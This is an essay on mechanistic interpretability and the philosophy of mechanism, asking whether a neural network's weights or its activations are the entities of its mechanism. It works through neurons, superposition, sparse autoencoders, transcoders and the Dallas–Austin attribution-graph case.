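# Are activations or weights the parts of a neural network's mechanism? Entities and activities in trained networks

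## Weights, activations and the question of what a network's parts are

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of multiplication and addition, with a few simple functions in between. Engineers design the chain, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers that the program multiplies by, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a score for each token that might come next.

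Nobody wrote the program that a trained neural network runs, so nobody starts out knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out by looking for mechanisms inside the network. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for entities and their activities, organised so that together they produce some behaviour. Someone explaining how the heart pumps blood can point to chambers that contract and valves that open and close, but a neural network has no such obvious parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list how to divide a network into parts among the field's open problems. They add that researchers often treat this as a purely empirical question, though unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may be influencing their work.

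Every number inside a network is either a weight or an activation. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a vector (a list of numbers), that the network computes for one particular input during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Even a small language model has many weights; a four-layer model that researchers took apart in 2026 has 67 million.

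### One neuron, with numbers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Further weights determine what the neuron contributes to the next stage. When researchers say that a neuron "reads" its input and "writes" its output, they mean only this multiplying and adding.

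Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 2), a ReLU that replaces negative values with 0, and an output weight of 3. On the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, so the activation is 3 and the output is 3×3 = 9. On the input (1, −1), the weighted sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the activation is 0 and the output is 0.

| Input | Weights (read; write) | Total | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
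| (1, 1) | (1, 2); 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 2); 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | (1, 2); 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row. The activation is not.

The last row shows why interpretability researchers talk about directions. A pair of numbers is an arrow in a plane, and a list of a thousand numbers is an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. The neuron's total measures how far the input points along the neuron's read direction, the arrow (1, 2). The input (2, −1) is at right angles to that arrow, so it contributes nothing, and neither would (200, −100). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists both the right angle and the ReLU's cut-off as ways a network can leave some of its weights unused on a given input.

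Neurons are arranged in layers, and all the neurons in a layer process the same input in parallel. Stacking each neuron's read weights as a row gives a weight matrix, and multiplying the input by this matrix yields all the totals at once. The pair (1, 2) would be one row among what may be thousands.

### The residual stream

Modern language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that makes the roles of weights and activations easy to see. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through an attention layer, a layer of neurons like the one above (an MLP layer), another attention layer, and so on. Each layer multiplies the current vector by its weights and adds the result to that vector. The running sum, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own. At any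 depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Suppose the example neuron writes along (3, 0) in a two-dimensional stream. When the stream holds (1, 1), the neuron adds 3×(3, 0) = (9, 0), and the stream becomes (10, 1). When the stream holds (1, −1), the neuron adds nothing. Neurons in real models differ from this one mainly in size and in the function they apply. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream.

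Attention layers consist of heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token's position in the text to another's. How much a head takes from each position depends on the text, so the network recomputes those amounts on every pass. Engineers often call these amounts "attention weights", which is confusing because they are activations. The head's weights are the fixed matrices it uses to compute them.

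The individual coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A quarter turn sends the stream vector (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and the read direction (1, 2) to (−2, 1), and the total is still 2 + 1 = 3. So "the first coordinate of the stream" is a poor candidate for a part of the network. The rotation also counts against treating a single weight as a part, since it changes the neuron's read weights from 1 and 2 to −2 and 1 without changing the model's behaviour.

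The rotation leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, however, because the ReLU acts on that number individually. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out these directions from all the others. That gave researchers a reason to try neurons first as the network's parts.

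### Why the ready-made units came into doubt

Early work on image models found some neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as curves or dog heads, and others that responded to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer. The model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

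The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. It represented more features when they were rare, which caused some interference between them.

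Rarity matters because features that are active at the same time can interfere with one another. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active, the measurement is 1 along its own arrow, about 0.31 along each neighbour and about −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and applying the ReLU leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are active, each measures only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them measures 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only the inactive feature.

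Such mistakes hardly matter if the features seldom occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more. If each occurs in half of inputs, 80% of all inputs contain two or more, and the scheme doesn't work.

Transformers seem to need to use their dimensions economically. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In the 2021 paper's example of a fifty-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream by the middle layer as it has dimensions. This ratio is only indirect evidence for superposition, and the direct demonstration comes from toy networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Superposition remains a contested hypothesis. Cammarata blames much of the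 early evidence on flawed architectures and weak tools, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as learned features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two observations besides superposition that drove the field away from neurons, though they go on to question the case for doing so. Representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, appeared to be spread over many neurons. Larger units do not obviously avoid these problems. One attention head may do several jobs, and Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of attention computation in their model that typically span several heads. A whole layer is too large a unit, rather than too small like a single weight, because it contains so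 many neurons or heads, doing so many things, that naming it explains very little.

### Two ways of learning the pieces

If the architecture does not supply good units, researchers can try to learn them from the network's behaviour. A decomposition splits a network's activations or weights into pieces that people can hope to understand one at a time.

Decompositions of activations start from the vectors that the network computes. Typically, a training procedure finds a large dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to approximately the right vector on any given input when scaled by amounts that depend on that input. Decompositions of weights instead write the network's fixed weights as a sum of simpler pieces. The sum is the same for every input, but which pieces the network needs to produce its usual output depends on the input.

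Both weight vectors and activation vectors can be split into parts in endlessly many ways. The read weights (1, 2) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 2), but also of (3, 3) and (−2, −1). The same is true of the stream vector (10, 1). Every method therefore needs a standard for what counts as a good piece, such as that few pieces should matter on any one input. Much of the difference between methods lies in which standards they use.

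The two families also rest on different ideas about where understanding begins. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and Olah argues that nobody can understand a weight without understanding the activations it connects, which suggests starting with the activations. Olah also grants that x and y get their meaning from how operations elsewhere in the program use them, and in a network the weights fix those operations. Understanding the activations therefore also depends on understanding the weights, so the analogy does not give activations a better claim to be the parts.

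Bushnaq and colleagues start from the parameters rather than the activations. They argue that methods based on activations usually fit a substitute for part of the network, built from functions of a different form, which makes the substitute hard to relate to "the actual objects that are doing the computations". By those objects they mean the network's parameters and nonlinearities (functions like the ReLU). This is a claim about which things in a network perform the computation, and a reconstruction score alone cannot settle it.

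### What is in dispute

A part is an entity that belongs to the mechanism for a particular behaviour, as a valve belongs to the mechanism for pumping blood. A piece of a network can be tidy, easy to label and useful for prediction without being a part. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that weight pieces which meet all their standards are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

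Because weights don't change during a run, it is unclear whether they can be parts of the mechanism. In the worked example, the weights were the same when the output was 9 and when it was 0, so they seem to be standing conditions rather than part of what happens. But changing only the read weight, from 2 to 0, makes the neuron give 3 on both inputs, which removes the difference between the two runs.

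If activations and weights both yield parts, the two decompositions may describe one mechanism or two. A single neuron that multiplies an activation of 3 by a weight of 3 to output 9 seems to have only one mechanism. In a language model, however, different procedures with different standards learn the two sets of parts, and the sets are not guaranteed to match. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition.

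The vocabulary makes these questions easier to get wrong. An activation is a number, and a neuron or feature is active on an input when its activation there is not zero. An activity, in the philosophers' sense, is something an entity does that produces change over time. On the input (1, −1), the example neuron has an activation of 0, so it is not active, but we can't tell from the numbers whether it is engaged in an activity, such as blocking a negative total. Bushnaq and colleagues write of pieces of weight that "activate" on certain words, although the pieces don't change. They also call the pieces they are looking for "mechanisms", whereas a philosopher would more often call them parts and keep "mechanism" for the organised whole. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" is ambiguous too, since it can mean either a direction inside the model or the thing in the world that the direction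 stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

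## What philosophers mean by entities and activities

The vocabulary of entities and activities comes from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which set out to describe what neurobiologists and molecular biologists look for when they look for a mechanism. On the paper's definition, a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes", which lead from a starting state (the set-up conditions) to a finishing state (the termination conditions). Nouns such as "receptor" or "ion" usually name the entities, while verbs such as "bind" or "diffuse" name the activities, which produce the changes.

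An entity needs the properties that make its activity possible. Often it must also have the right location, structure and orientation. Activities must have a certain order, rate and duration. For example, a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, binds to a receptor because of the structure and charges of the two molecules, and diffusion brings it there only if the two cells are close together. "Regular" means that the mechanism works the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

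Machamer and colleagues also want the description to have no gaps. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can replace an arrow with a verb, that step is still unexplained. This is one reason they insist on activities as well as entities. A list of entities and their successive states would leave out what the arrows stand for.

### A nerve signal, item by item

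The paper's main example is chemical neurotransmission, in which one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The release depends on an earlier electrical change at the end of the first cell, called depolarisation, which the paper analyses in detail.

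At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Its membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that can open to let sodium ions through. Part of each channel is a helix with evenly spaced positive charges. When an electrical change spreads along the cell, it repels those charges, and the helix rotates and opens a pore. The protein bends, which moves a hairpin-shaped section into the pore, and the charges on that section make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then enter the cell until its inside peaks at roughly +50 millivolts.

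The table sorts the items in the whole process, leaving out several intermediate steps.

| Step | Entities | Activities | Set-up conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel opens | Helix, hairpin section | Repelling, rotating, bending | Charges on the helix; the spreading electrical change |
| Sodium enters the first cell | Sodium ions, channel | Diffusing, attracting | Different sodium concentrations inside and outside |
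| The signal crosses the gap | First cell, neurotransmitter molecules | Releasing, diffusing | The two cells lie close together |
| The second cell responds | Neurotransmitter molecules, receptors | Binding, depolarising | Structures and charges that allow binding |

Set-up conditions are the relevant entities, with their properties and arrangement, as they stand when the process begins, so they are not a third category alongside entities and activities. Machamer and colleagues write that most of these features "are not inputs into the mechanism but are parts of the mechanism". For example, the charges on the helix were there before the signal arrived, but biologists still include them in the explanation.

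This matters for the weights of a neural network, which are also in place before each run begins. But the paper uses "parts" loosely here, to cover charges and distances as well as molecules, so something in the set-up isn't necessarily an entity in its own right. The paper also gives no rule for distinguishing the parts in the set-up from the surroundings. It calls temperature and acidity important too, but includes them in the usually unstated "other things being equal" clause.

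### Parts with interactions and parts with operations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists two other definitions alongside this one. Stuart Glennan (2002) defines a mechanism for a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour "by the interaction of a number of parts", where "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations" can describe the interaction. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of its component parts", the operations of those parts and their organisation.

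A generalisation is change-relating if it describes how a change in one thing alters another, and invariant if it still holds when somebody makes the change. For the example neuron from the previous section, one such generalisation is that the activation equals the larger of x₁ + 2x₂ and 0. Here the inputs and the activation vary, and the read weights are constants. But we could instead write w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and let the weights vary as well. Glennan's definition therefore gives different results depending on whether we consider only the changes that happen during a run or all those that an experimenter could make.

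In earlier work, Glennan also required parts to be robust enough that one could in principle take them out of the mechanism and study them elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this requirement as perhaps too strong for biology, where some parts become unstable outside their setting. For networks, the requirement is too easy to meet, because anyone can copy a weight matrix into another program and multiply test vectors by it, even if the matrix plays no role in the behaviour under study.

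Bechtel and Abrahamsen's word "operation" suits computing because engineers already call multiplication and the ReLU operations. It is also less philosophically loaded than "activity", since according to Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Bechtel does not use it to make a claim about fundamental categories. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition requires a mechanism to have a function, which excludes mechanisms that serve no end. Later formulations dropped both this requirement and the demand for regularity.

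All three definitions include a phenomenon, parts, some kind of causation and an organisation. A network's weights might be parts, properties of parts, or part of the organisation, as a record of which neurons connect to which and how strongly.

### Are activities a category of their own?

Machamer and colleagues call themselves dualists, meaning they take entities and activities to be two distinct kinds of thing. Kaiser divides this position into three claims: activities do not reduce to the properties of entities, neither kind occurs in a mechanism without the other, and neither is more basic. Monists reject the first claim. In earlier work, Glennan held that two parts interact when one of them changes in some respect and this brings about a change in the other's properties. This account requires only entities, properties and changes.

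The dualists' best argument is about the phrase "brings about". In a muscle cell, channels in a calcium store open, and afterwards calcium ions are somewhere else. Listing these two changes doesn't tell us how one led to the other, but saying that the store releases calcium does. James Tabery objected that Glennan's interactions leave the bringing about unexplained, and that only an activity can explain it. Kalewold (2024), in *The hybrid account of activities*, illustrates the point by imagining the universe frozen in time. All the entities would still be there, with their capacities and many of their other properties, but there would be no activities and no mechanism would be working.

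Piccinini (2017), in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers*, gives the monist's answer. Properties include causal powers, and an activity occurs when a power is combined with a partner that lets it manifest. Salt has the power to dissolve in water, and water has the power to dissolve salt. When the two are combined, the salt dissolves, and explaining this seems to require no further category of thing.

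This greatly weakens the frozen universe argument. The thought experiment shows that activities aren't the same as capacities, but a monist who identifies activities with the manifesting of capacities can agree that freezing the universe would stop every activity. Machamer and colleagues also argue that we know aspirin can relieve headaches only because we know that it does. Kaiser points out that a defender of powers can accept this too, since our concept of a power may depend on its manifestations even if activities aren't a separate category. The black box argument is harder for the monist to answer. One reply, which Kaiser also reports, is that it is up to laboratory scientists to find out how one change brings about another. Dualists are not much better off. Critics such as Stathis Psillos and James Woodward complain that dualists never say what production is, and others object that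 it is hard to explain in terms of activities how several causes add up to one effect.

The monists seem to have the stronger metaphysical argument, though dualist vocabulary remains closer to how scientists talk. Glennan now speaks of entities and activities and accepts that mechanisms need both, but still denies that they are distinct categories. The dispute matters little for neural networks, since neither side's description of a neuron settles whether its weights are parts. A dualist would say that the example neuron engages in the activity of responding to (1, 1) by virtue of its read weights, while a monist would say that the weights give it a power that the input (1, 1) causes to manifest.

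### Properties, states and background conditions

Whether weights are parts of a network's mechanism depends largely on what counts as an entity. Kaiser takes entities to be material objects that bear properties and are wholly present at each moment. A sodium channel is an entity, and the charge on its helix is one of its properties. A property can matter to how a mechanism behaves without being a part of it. For example, a pendulum's length largely determines how fast it swings, but the rod is a part of the pendulum and the length is not. A weight might be a thing stored in the network, or it might be a property that describes how strongly a neuron responds to one of its inputs. If it is a property, the neuron is the part, and the weight belongs to the mechanism as a property of that part.

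Activities also differ from states. An activity occurs over time and has stages, whereas a state is a condition that something is in. The resting voltage of −70 millivolts is a state, and the inflow of sodium is an activity. On this distinction, an activation looks more like a state. The example neuron's activation of 3 is the value it reaches, and the activity is the multiplying, adding and thresholding that produces that value. So activations don't have a better claim than weights to be part of the mechanism merely because they vary. A number is not an activity, whether it changes or stays fixed, so including either activations or weights requires an argument that they are entities or properties.

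The line between states and activities is not perfectly sharp. Kaiser counts an ion channel's staying open as an activity, because the nerve signal depends on some channels remaining open for a certain period, even though they don't change during that time. Kaiser also allows entities to take part passively, as a calcium pump does when a molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, binds to it. But every part has to be involved in an activity at least once between the mechanism's beginning and its end, so a stopped watch is not a mechanism.

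Being involved in an activity is not quite enough, because background conditions have effects too. Kalewold gives the example of acidity. Hydrogen ions influence how proteins fold and bind through an underlying mechanism, but biologists explaining how an enzyme switches on treat acidity as background. The same ions may be productive in some other mechanism. Kalewold proposes that productive activities are robust difference-makers to the next stage of the mechanism, so the distinction depends on what counts as robust.

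*On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life* (Kalewold 2021) bases good parthood partly on whether a part enables activities. Weights enable everything a network does, but so does the power supply, and nobody thinks the power supply is part of the mechanism by which a language model picks a verb form. Separating the two requires a test of relevance to the particular phenomenon, and the best-known test relies on experimental manipulation.

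### What philosophers have counted as parts of a network

Several recent works apply this framework to neural networks. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026; XAI is explainable AI) and Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) argue that researchers should study networks much as biologists study organisms. Williams and colleagues use the framework to make sense of what interpretability researchers already do, as do Millière and Buckner in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a related framework to define the field. The examples in these works imply different answers to whether weights are parts, though none of the works sets out to decide the question.

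| Work | Entities | Activities | Place of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabiza | Neurons, filters, circuits, layers | Convolution, ReLU, pooling | A set-up condition, but also what filters consist of |
| Millière and Buckner | Attention heads, neurons, patterns of activation | Operations that turn some features into others | None of their own |
| Kästner and Crook | Any unit or structure with a function in the system | Whatever those components do | Values that training sets |
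| Williams and colleagues | Features, on the field's working assumption | Causal interactions among internal representations | Structural components that often match no clear function |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Features, as "unseen entities" | Computations over representations | The implementation level |

Rabiza gives the most explicit mapping. In general terms, the entities are "medium-independent vehicles" and the activities are the manipulations of these vehicles. A vehicle is whatever carries the values that a computation works on, and it is medium-independent because the same computation could run on voltages, gears or anything else with enough distinct states. This seems to describe activations, which the network transforms at every layer, and to leave out the weights.

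Rabiza's worked example is a convolutional network, a kind that engineers use for images. One of its entities is the filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Suppose a filter has the weights (−1, 1) and the network applies it to a row of four pixels with brightnesses 5, 5, 9 and 9. The results are 0, 4 and 0, so the filter responds only where the brightness changes. Rabiza describes filters as sliding and detecting features, so here a group of weights is an entity with activities.

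The same chapter also describes initialising the parameters as a set-up condition for recognising an image. This must mean loading the trained values, since training has already finished by then. The two descriptions are compatible, just as a sodium channel can be both an entity and part of the set-up.

One of Rabiza's case studies gives similar support. Researchers at OpenAI worked out how a group of neurons in an image model detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to detect them in the same way. The hand-made detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood how the neurons work together. They reproduced the mechanism by specifying weights, but their success is equally consistent with the weights being parts of it and with the weights being properties of the neurons or connections between them, since the rebuilt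 network also contained neurons.

Kästner and Crook understand entities very broadly. For them, a functionally relevant component can be any unit or structure that serves a specific function, including circuits and representations spread over many neurons. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names.

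Kästner and Crook mention parameters only as numbers set during training, but they say that what needs explaining is the structure a network learns rather than the architecture its programmers chose. In an ordinary network the weights are what training changes, so learned structure has to be structure in the weights or something that follows from them.

Millière and Buckner warn that staring at a model's parameters won't reveal how it performs a task. This is true, but it is a point about human understanding and doesn't show that weights aren't parts of the mechanism. They make the same complaint about a complete mathematical description of the network, and a table of raw activations would be no more enlightening. Similarly, a list of every molecule in a cell doesn't explain the cell, although the molecules are among its parts.

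Williams and colleagues observe that individual parameters often fail to correspond to meaningful functions, as do individual neurons and attention heads. This is no more an objection to treating larger components of the weights as parts of the mechanism than it is to treating larger patterns of activation that way.

Millière and Buckner describe a network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads or neurons, its edges are the flow of information between them, and a circuit is a portion of the graph that produces some behaviour. They also call circuits "chains of operations", which makes a circuit sound like a series of activities rather than a group of entities. Weights have no node of their own in either description, but a head includes its weight matrices, so anyone who counts heads as entities has already included some weights.

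Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to leaving weights out on principle. They write that the variables that matter in a model's computation are generally features rather than neurons or parameters, and that researchers have to posit and discover these features as physicists did with subatomic particles. They adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which separate the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. Multiplication by the weights belongs to the implementation, and they place the explanations researchers want at the other two levels.

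Their standard for a good explanation follows the same division. An explanation is faithful to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's at each layer. Explanations can therefore be equally faithful even if they assign different weights. Suppose every input in the range has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). Read weights of (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give totals of 3 and 6 for these two inputs, so an explanation could assign the neuron either pair and be equally faithful. But the input (1, −1), which is outside the range, gives an activation of 0 with the first pair and 1 with the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explanations are for understanding why a network does what it does on new inputs, and anyone who wants to understand that has reason to care which weights the neuron has.

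### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

Rabiza discusses an objection to looking for entities and activities in a neural network. Strict mechanists hold that a mechanistic explanation must specify all the causally relevant parts and operations, with no placeholders. A neural network is usually an abstract specification of a computation. Except on some unusual hardware, a computer carries out that computation by multiplying matrices, and no physical object corresponds to each neuron. A description in terms of neurons and layers would then be mathematics, with no entities that do anything.

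Rabiza replies that the network's function still constrains the hardware, because the hardware must have enough distinct states to keep the network's values apart. Rabiza also accepts that a description at this level is incomplete and can be called a "mechanism sketch", but argues that it is enough for explaining AI systems, where the physical details rarely matter.

The other reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, defined by what they are for. Rabiza's example, taken from a 2015 book by Gualtiero Piccinini, is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape and the reading device have functions and an organisation, and together they explain what the machine computes, even if nobody ever builds one.

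These replies justify using the mechanists' methods on networks, and Rabiza explicitly leaves open what networks really are. The Turing machine is a weaker answer to the objection, because an unbuilt machine has organised components but nothing happens in it. If activities must be actual and take time, as Kaiser holds, an unbuilt machine has none.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* gives a better answer. Machamer and colleagues say that an algorithm "becomes an actual mechanism of a very different kind" once somebody writes it in a programming language and runs it on hardware. This description fits a network during a forward pass but not a file of weights on a disk, which is like the stopped watch.

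The drawback is that the entities in the physical mechanism are chips and the charges in them, and one circuit may do the arithmetic for thousands of neurons in turn. Calling a neuron or a feature an entity then means that it has a role in the computation, not that it is a separate object. The same is true of weights and activations, since both are numbers stored in the computer's memory that the processor reads during a pass. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer either as the parts of a network.

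## Activation features as candidate parts

Most researchers look for the parts of a language model among its activations. They do so with good reason, because the activations differ between a run that ends in "Austin" and one that ends in "Sacramento", while the weights stay the same. But an activation vector can have thousands of coordinates that mean little individually, so researchers first need a way to split it into more meaningful pieces.

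### Splitting a vector

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on vectors collected from the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard formulas. With the common choice of a ReLU, the autoencoder computes the following for an activation vector x:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

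x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E and the constants b turn x into a list of coefficients, f, most of which should be zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient, then adds the results and the constants c to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), the squared error plus a penalty that grows as more coefficients are nonzero or as they get larger. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

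Suppose x has two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions, arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the encoder measures x along the same three arrows, with all the constants at zero. For the vector (2, 0), the measurements are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2×(1, 0) = (2, 0), which equals x. For (−2, 0), the coefficients after the ReLU are 0, 1 and 1, and the decoder returns (−1, 0), which is half the correct length. How good a dictionary is therefore depends on which vectors the model tends to produce. Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues studied eight, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

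### Imitating a step

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one place in the network and leaves open how the network gets from there to the next vector. Transcoders address the step itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use almost the same formulas:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

T(x) = Dz + c

Here x is the input to an MLP layer, and T is trained to match the layer's output by minimising ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients. The trained T is a wider substitute for the layer, with fewer units active at a time. Each unit has a read direction (a row of E) and a write direction (a column of D).

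This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects another. If a feature writes along d and a feature in a later layer reads along e, the first contributes z × (d · e) directly to the second, where z is the first feature's coefficient. d · e is the same kind of weighted sum that a neuron computes. With d = (2, 1) and e = (1, 2), it is 4, so a coefficient of 0.5 contributes 2 and a coefficient of 3 contributes 12. Only z depends on the input, so d · e is the same on every run and can be informative alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's read direction by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

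Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature write to several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, the features at layer m have these coefficients:

a(m) = JumpReLU(E(m) x(m))

The approximation of that layer's MLP output then draws on the features of every layer up to m:

ŷ(m) = D(1→m) a(1) + D(2→m) a(2) + … + D(m→m) a(m)

JumpReLU leaves a total unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. Training minimises the sum of all the layers' squared errors plus a sparsity penalty.

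Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The substitute's output on that prompt then matches the model's exactly.

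### Three things called a feature

"Feature" can mean the direction, its coefficient on one input or the content that researchers attribute to them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction a feature vector, the coefficient a feature activation and the pattern in the input a feature. In the philosophical terms that Williams and colleagues recommend, the direction is the vehicle of a representation and the outside thing it stands for is the content.

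| Sense of "feature" | Example | Changes with the input? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The arrow (1, 0) | No | A property that vectors have to different degrees |
| Coefficient | 2, for the vector (2, 0) | Yes | A state |
| Content | Texas | No, if the label is right | None, since Texas is outside the network |

A direction specifies a measurable property of an activation vector. The coefficient is the value of that property on one input, so it is a state, like a nerve cell's resting voltage. The property belongs to the vector, or to the residual stream that holds it. None of the three senses is an activity.

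Transcoder features come closer to being entities. Each one is a unit that reads a direction, applies a threshold and writes an output, much as a neuron does. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the word "feature" for such units because it captures their computational role, and they say it suits the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder less well. But the units belong to the transcoder, which researchers built, so we need a further argument to show that the original network contains anything like them.

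Anyone who considers features to be parts because they change with the input must mean the coefficients, since a dictionary's directions are as constant as the weights.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known demonstration of what features can explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

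To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the most likely outputs. Its arrows show how much one node directly contributes to another. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activate them, and grouped those with related labels by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, and "capital" features contribute to "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features and then to the answer. A shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" features also contributes.

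Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

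Biologists use this kind of evidence to identify parts. The "Texas" features are active on this prompt, and changing them alters what comes later without disturbing the parallel path. The labels also fit the outcome, because changing the state should change the capital. The switch to Sacramento is hard to explain without mentioning something that stands for California. The weights alone can't explain it, since they were the same before and after.

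The evidence has limits. The researchers changed groups of features rather than single ones, and set them to negative multiples of their usual values, which the model would not normally produce. Some of the internal effects follow automatically from how they intervene, so they put most trust in changes to the output. They also report satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the measured effect of removing the first feature. Features of this kind clearly do more than describe the network's behaviour.

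### Is a feature a thing, and does anything read it?

A strict mechanist can accept all this and still deny that a "Texas" feature is a part. Kaiser holds that entities are things that bear properties. On that view, a coefficient of 2 along some direction is a state of the residual stream, just as pointing to three is a state of a clock's hour hand and not another part of the clock.

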